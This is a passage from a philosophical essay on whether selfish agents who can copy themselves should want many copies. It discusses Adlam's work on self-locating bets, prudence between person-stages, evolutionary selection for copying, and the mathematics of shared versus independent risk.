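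Alternatively, identical copies might add nothing to the weight of an experience. The chance of experiencing a win would then stay at one in a billion, and temporary copies would be useless to a selfish gambler. Yudkowsky, like Mallah, thinks this view gives too much weight to brains that form by chance in a very large universe. He also points out that each of the trillion winners could look at a slightly different picture and forget the detail before the merger. They would then have had a trillion different experiences, and the puzzle would return.

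Quantum branching suggests a solution. If the winner split into a trillion branches instead, their total measure would stay the same, and so would the chance of experiencing a win. But Yudkowsky can't see how a similar rule could apply to programs, since the number of processors that run a mind can go up or down.

This would need some justification as a rule about what to expect, but not as a rule about what to care about. If Anna scores each branch by her continuers' average experience and weights the branches by measure, she already follows the rule in this case. She gives a win a weight of one billionth at both five seconds and fifteen, so the bookmaker can't sell her both bets, and the temporary copies neither help nor harm her.

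### What bets among copies reveal

Philosophers often use bets to work out what probabilities a person should assign. Emily Adlam argues in *Against Self-Location* that when copies bet on which copy they are, their odds reflect only whom they care about.

Adlam gives a general rule. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the winnings of each copy, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be how much the copies care about money that goes to each. They want to maximise the sum of c × W. An agent who assigns each copy a probability p maximises the sum of p × W. The two agree if

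pᵢ = cᵢ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

In her example, five copies are numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each is fed in proportion to its number. If the copies care equally about all five, the odds are 2/5 for the number 1 and 1/5 for the number 10. If they care about each copy in proportion to the food it received, the odds are 1/9 and 5/9. Once they have decided how much to care about each copy, they have nothing left to discover about the odds. By contrast, someone who bets on a loaded die to win money still has to find out how often it lands on six.

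With copies, however, there may be no missing fact about which one a person will become. Suppose a machine destroys a woman and makes two copies of her, then dyes the left one's hair blue and the right one's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can wonder what colour her hair is. But someone watching already knows everything about both women, and no physical process has put the original into one copy instead of the other. If one of the dyes stings, though, a copy with sore eyes can wonder whether the blue dye stings, which is an ordinary question that anyone could investigate.

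Adlam argues that repeating the experiment many times could reveal the right odds only if we followed one woman from trial to trial. We could then identify her by her earlier results and ask an ordinary question about what happens to her next.

She also considers a bet on whether you are a Boltzmann brain, which is a brain that forms by chance and usually lasts only a moment. Even if most beings with your present experiences were Boltzmann brains, you could reasonably bet that you aren't one, because a Boltzmann brain wouldn't last long enough to use its winnings. The trillion lottery winners, who have ten seconds each, are in nearly the same position.

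Adlam doesn't discuss that lottery, but her view clearly applies to it. If there is only one world, the gambler has an ordinary one-in-a-billion chance of winning. She holds that the odds of being a particular copy can only divide up the probability that a possible world already has, so a trillion winners would have to share that billionth. If the lottery is quantum and both outcomes occur, she would treat all the branches as parts of one world. The gambler's odds of being a winner would then be 99.9% if he cares about each copy in proportion to its branch's measure, and one in a billion if he cares about each branch in proportion to its measure, however many copies it contains.

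Her argument about what bets can reveal is convincing, but it doesn't prove that there is no fact about which copy a person will be. Someone who believes in souls could think that Anna's soul will enter one of the ten bodies. Bets wouldn't reveal which one, though, so they would need some other reason to prefer one set of odds.

### Reasons to care about the next stage

If no deep fact makes any later experience Anna's, why should she care about any of it? *Prudence and Perdurance* addresses this question for ordinary lives, in which nobody divides. It adopts Lewis's picture of a person as a series of stages and argues that each stage has a reason to promote the wellbeing of later stages. These reasons are purely instrumental, meaning they come from what the stage already wants or would want after ideal reflection.

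To be an agent, a stage must make plans that only later stages can carry out. Suppose a pianist cares only about a performance in three years. She still needs someone to eat, practise and stay alive until then, so she has a reason to look after the next stage.

Another argument relies on the principle that people should defer to the desires they expect to have later, unless they expect to be irrational or to lose evidence. Someone who breaks this rule can lose money for nothing. For example, Freddie usually eats beef. On Monday he pays a dollar to have kangaroo on Wednesday instead, although he expects to prefer beef by Tuesday. On Tuesday he pays another dollar to change it back, so he has spent two dollars to get the beef he would have had anyway. If a stage adopts the desires it expects the next stage to have, it will want those desires satisfied, and on one common theory, promoting a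 person's wellbeing is just satisfying her desires.

These arguments concern only the next stage, and a thirteen-year-old might not care what happens to him at eighty-nine. *Prudence and Perdurance* extends the reasoning with a chain of anticipation. A man about to sit down anticipates sitting, and if he learned that he would also spill hot coffee on his leg, he would anticipate the burn too. Since each stage would ideally anticipate everything that happens to the next, including what the next anticipates, concern can pass along the chain to old age. The paper concedes that critics can reject several of these steps. It also claims only that each stage has a reason to promote some part of later stages' wellbeing, which is much weaker than wanting their lives to go well overall.

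The paper doesn't discuss division, and its arguments give Anna little reason to want ten continuers. If the pianist divides into ten, only one of them has to reach the concert hall, and the other nine are useful mainly in case that one doesn't get there. If she is hungry, she needs only one continuer who eats.

Adopting the desires of later selves is also difficult when there are several. Upstairs Anna and downstairs Anna will each want all of their aunt's 100 dollars, so if Anna adopts both desires the night before, she wants each woman to have all the money. She could settle for 50 dollars each, but the principle doesn't specify how to weigh one continuer against another. It also gives her no reason to make more of them, since a copy who never exists has no desires for Anna to expect.

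### If anticipation is only a preference

If Adlam is right, nothing about the world determines which of the ten Annas to expect to be. A defender of the maximising claim might then say that the objection from experience fails, because it relies on Anna wanting her own future experience, which would not be a definite thing.

Anna can make it definite by saying what she wants for her continuers. She might want at least one of them on each branch to have a good life, or want their average day to be good. Both goals are about memory, causation and how people's days go, and neither requires a fact about which woman will be Anna. An extra copy helps only as insurance or by improving the average. One such goal refutes the maximising claim, even if Anna can't show that anyone else ought to share it, just as Omohundro's chess robot couldn't show that anyone else ought to care about chess.

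The objection is weaker if we treat anticipation as a preference. Lewis asks "Who needs two?", suggesting that anyone who understood survival would see no use for a second continuer. But someone who adds up all his continuers' good lives, as Gustafsson and Kosonen recommend, is also recognisably selfish, and he will want as many continuers as can live well. Armstrong's two kinds of selfish copy similarly disagreed about whom to count. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't determine how many copies a person should want.

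Some philosophers think that anticipation is more than a preference. Merricks (2022) holds in *Self and Identity* that what matters in survival is that it is appropriate to anticipate a future person's experiences as one's own and to have self-interested concern about them. If so, Anna could be right or wrong about whose breakfast to look forward to. But even if it is appropriate for her to look forward to all ten breakfasts, it doesn't follow that ten are better for her than one.

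Anna may find it harder to feel what her chosen goal implies. Suppose one of her ten continuers will wake in terrible pain and the other nine will be well. If she wants only that at least one continuer should have a good life, she should be perfectly calm tonight. If she wants a good average, she should be slightly worried. Many people in her position would be terrified, and would give up a great deal to spare the one who will suffer. That fear suggests that they give priority to their worst-off continuer, so for them every additional copy is a risk.

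## Whether natural selection supports maximising copies

People who would be terrified if one of their copies were suffering will probably make few copies of themselves. Others will make many, and most of those copies will share their enthusiasm for copying. If one agent in a million doubles its numbers every year while everyone else's stay the same, the doublers will match all the rest after 20 years and outnumber them by about a thousand to one after 30. One could conclude that future agents will mostly care about having copies, and perhaps that we should too.

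Turchin's view that most evolved values are world-caring rests on a similar thought. He says evolution favours those with descendants "in the largest share of all possible worlds". But evolution happens within each branch, and nothing on one branch competes with anything on another. So his remark makes most sense as a claim about what most branches contain, weighted by measure. Suppose some people inherit a willingness to enter Bob's lottery, and a single draw with a one in ten chance of winning decides the fate of every player on Earth. After ten such draws, players exist on only one ten-billionth of the measure. On nearly all the rest, only people who never played are left.

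This explains why such players would be rare, but it doesn't show that evolved people want copies. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, suggests that evolution may at best produce creatures that care about their number of offspring, or about things that lead to offspring, such as food and sex. A liking for food and sex helped Anna's ancestors reproduce, but it doesn't make her want to switch on a duplicating machine.

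Selection could act faster on people who live as software. Hanson notes that ordinary human evolution is slow. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a small minority. Software people could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them, and would pass on their values much more reliably than parents do. Investors might speed up this selection by lending money to those most willing to copy themselves and work for low wages.

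But Hanson expects that people who "go wild in copying" because they like having copies would be more numerous for a while, then end up with less wealth and fewer copies than people who copied only when it was profitable. He expects selection to favour whatever brings a line of copies the highest long-term return, which may sometimes mean spending on new skills or even leisure.

### Why being common is not a reason

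Suppose nevertheless that most future agents make copies whenever they can. This gives Anna, who wants to finish a novel, no reason to do the same. Influenza viruses are common because they copy themselves well, and nobody thinks this is a reason to imitate them.

Reproductive success differs from getting what one wants. If Anna finishes her novel and leaves no copies, she has got what she wanted, but her fitness is zero. If the two were the same, predicting that selection favours maximising copies would also justify doing so. The philosopher Schulz describes a similar view, on which evolution and economic choice both maximise "fundamentally the same quantity", called fitness in one case and utility in the other. This is useful as an analogy, and Okasha makes good use of it.

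Hanson tells people who don't want to be copied much to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". They could live on their investments and, by becoming software, be practically immortal. Someone with ordinary goals might be delighted with this.

There is an exception when numbers decide the outcome. Suppose Anna wants an island to stay wild, a family of 100 copies wants to build on it, and her town will decide by majority vote. If nobody else votes, the family will outvote her, but Anna and 100 copies of her could outvote the family.

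Being outnumbered gives her a reason to make copies only if it harms her goal and copies can prevent the harm. The copies must also keep her goal and do less harm to it than they prevent. Even then, something else might work better, such as buying the island or winning over some of the family. If copies are the best remedy, she needs enough of them to win the vote, and any beyond 101 would only be a precaution against illness or a change of heart.

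The family might respond by making more copies, and Anna might do the same, until each side had 10,000 voters and the town was unbearably crowded. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses races like this, which leave everyone worse off than some available alternative, and his remedy is an agreement. Anna and the family could agree to keep to the numbers they started with, since neither wants a crowded town.

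Such an agreement is no use with a family that wants copies for their own sake. Carlsmith calls agents of this general kind "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A rival with another goal can often keep up by using the same methods and spending the gains differently at the end, an idea Carlsmith takes from Paul Christiano. Anna could copy herself as fast as any locust until the vote, and then stop. This is probably the best argument from selection for the maximising claim, because relentless competition might force agents with very different goals to all copy themselves at full speed.

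However, Carlsmith doubts that imitation always works. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which makes no sense for someone who wanted to use the galaxy. Similarly, if the only way to outnumber the family were to cover the island with Annas, winning would defeat Anna's purpose. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits on such competition, although the amount of control this might take frightens him. A law against packing the electorate would serve Anna better than any number of copies.

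### Two ways to have as many as possible

Suppose Anna does decide to maximise her copies. She has a million of them and must choose between two options in each of ten rounds. Option A multiplies their number by 3 or by 0.1, depending on a single fair coin toss for all of them. Option B always multiplies it by 1.1.

On average, A multiplies the number by (3 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55 per round. After ten rounds the expected number per starting copy is 1.55^10, or about 80, while B gives 1.1^10, or about 2.6. But the median result under A, with five good tosses and five bad ones, is

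3^5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.002.

Anna would then have about 2,400 of her million copies left, compared with 2.6 million under B. A does better than B only if at least eight of the ten tosses are good, and the probability of that is about 5.5%. Almost three quarters of A's expected number of copies comes from the one case in 1,024 where every toss is good and the million copies become 59 billion.

Anna could also divide her copies between the options. Biologists call spreading risk like this bet-hedging, and Okasha mentions that selection can favour it. If a quarter of her copies take A in each round and the rest take B, a good toss multiplies the total by 1.575 and a bad one by 0.85.

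| Plan | Expected number per starting copy | Median number per starting copy |
|---|---|---|
| All take A | 80 | 0.002 |
| All take B | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| A quarter take A | 6.9 | 4.3 |

It is unclear which column the instruction to have as many copies as possible refers to. If the tosses are quantum events, Mallah's sum over all branches favours putting everyone on A. Turchin's phrase about the largest share of worlds favours B instead, because copies that take B outnumber copies that take A in branches that make up almost 95% of the measure.

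### Shared and independent risks

The median is so low because all the copies depend on the same toss. Suppose instead that each copy who takes A tosses her own coin, and a bad toss leaves her with a one in ten chance of surviving. In a population of a million, about half the tosses in each round will be good, so the population will multiply by very nearly 1.55 per round, reaching about 80 million. The average is then also the typical result, but only if the population starts large. If a copy started alone, her line would have a 57% chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is about 0.4%.

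Okasha explains how this affects natural selection by comparing two types of animal. One always has 5 offspring, and the other has 1 or 9 with equal chance. If predators cause the variation and strike each animal independently, both types average 5 offspring and neither outgrows the other. If the weather causes it, all the risky animals have a good or a bad year together. Over one good year and one bad one, the risky type multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9 and the safe type by 5 × 5 = 25, so the safe type takes over in the long run.

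When there are risks of both kinds, and conditions in one year don't affect the next, selection in a large population favours the type with the highest value of

sum of p(s) × log r(s),

where p(s) is the probability of shared conditions s, such as a harsh winter, and r(s) is the average number of offspring in those conditions. Independent risks disappear into the average r(s) before we take the logarithm. Shared risks don't, and because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, a few terrible years can outweigh many good ones. Using natural logarithms, B scores 0.10. A scores 0.44 if every copy tosses her own coin and −0.60 if they share one.

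In Heller and Nehama's summary, long-run growth is highest for agents with logarithmic utility for shared risks and linear utility for independent ones. Hanson (1997) suggests in *Evolved Preferences* that this might be why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague. That is only a guess, since such fears have many other possible explanations.

The economist Arthur Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, shows that selection can favour a choice that looks plainly worse to the individual. In an example Okasha takes from him, one gamble gives everyone 9 offspring or everyone 1, on a single toss. The other gives each individual 8.5 or 1, on separate tosses. (The half is an average.) Anyone who wants many offspring of her own should take the first, since it offers the same chance of a bigger prize. Yet selection favours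 the second, because it multiplies a large population by 4.75 every generation, while the first typically multiplies it by only 3 per generation over many generations. So the behaviour that becomes common isn't always what an individual should choose, even if all she wants is offspring.

Okasha notes that the conflict disappears if individuals care about how many offspring they have relative to the population average. Selection changes each type's share of the population, and no share can exceed 100%, so a very large success adds little to a type's average share. If half of a population takes A, with one coin toss deciding the outcome for all of them, and half takes B, the expected share of those who take A falls to 41% after one round and about 11% after ten, although their expected number is far larger. Okasha doubts that evolution could easily produce creatures who care about relative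 numbers, because they would have to keep track of everyone else's offspring.

The rule also depends on how shared risks arise. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) treats births and deaths as continuous and distinguishes changes in their rates from disasters that suddenly reduce a population. When age makes no difference, shared changes in the rates matter no more than independent ones. *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) identifies conditions in which shared variation in fertility at young ages even speeds up growth. Neither result supports option A, because losing nine copies in ten on one toss is a sudden disaster rather than a change in rates.

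### Which number matters for influence

The influence argument values copies for what they do, so the number that matters depends on the goal. Omohundro's chess robot has linear returns as long as good opponents never run out. To maximise the expected number of wins, it should put all its copies on A in every round, even with a shared coin. It will then almost certainly end up with almost no copies. In nearly every world, selection would therefore eliminate the agents for whom the case for maximising copies is strongest.

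For goals with diminishing returns, the typical number of copies matters more. Okasha retells a story about a professional gambler who prefers one copy of a book to an even chance of three copies or none. He doesn't mind risk, but he has no use for a second copy. Many of Anna's goals are like this. If what her copies achieve grows with the square root of their number, so that four times as many copies do twice as much, then after ten rounds A is worth 1.3, B 1.6 and the divided plan 2.3. If the million copies she starts with are enough to do the whole job, B is certain to leave her with enough, while A has about a 17% chance of doing so.

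These goals favour caution, as selection does when risks are shared, but they don't match its logarithmic rule exactly. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with logarithmic utility would refuse any gamble that might leave no copies, whatever the prize. Hardly any goal justifies that. Someone who wants a novel finished would accept a tiny risk of losing every copy if that made the novel much more likely to be finished.

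In a note to his 1994 article, Hanson suggests that evolution should favour long-term utility that is linear up to nearly the whole world's wealth. He suggests that this implies roughly logarithmic values for short, independent periods. The limit on total wealth is essential, because an agent with linear utility and no limit would choose A every time. If there is room for only a thousand times as many copies as Anna has now, B fills the space after 73 rounds, while A has about a 3% chance of having filled it at any point by then.
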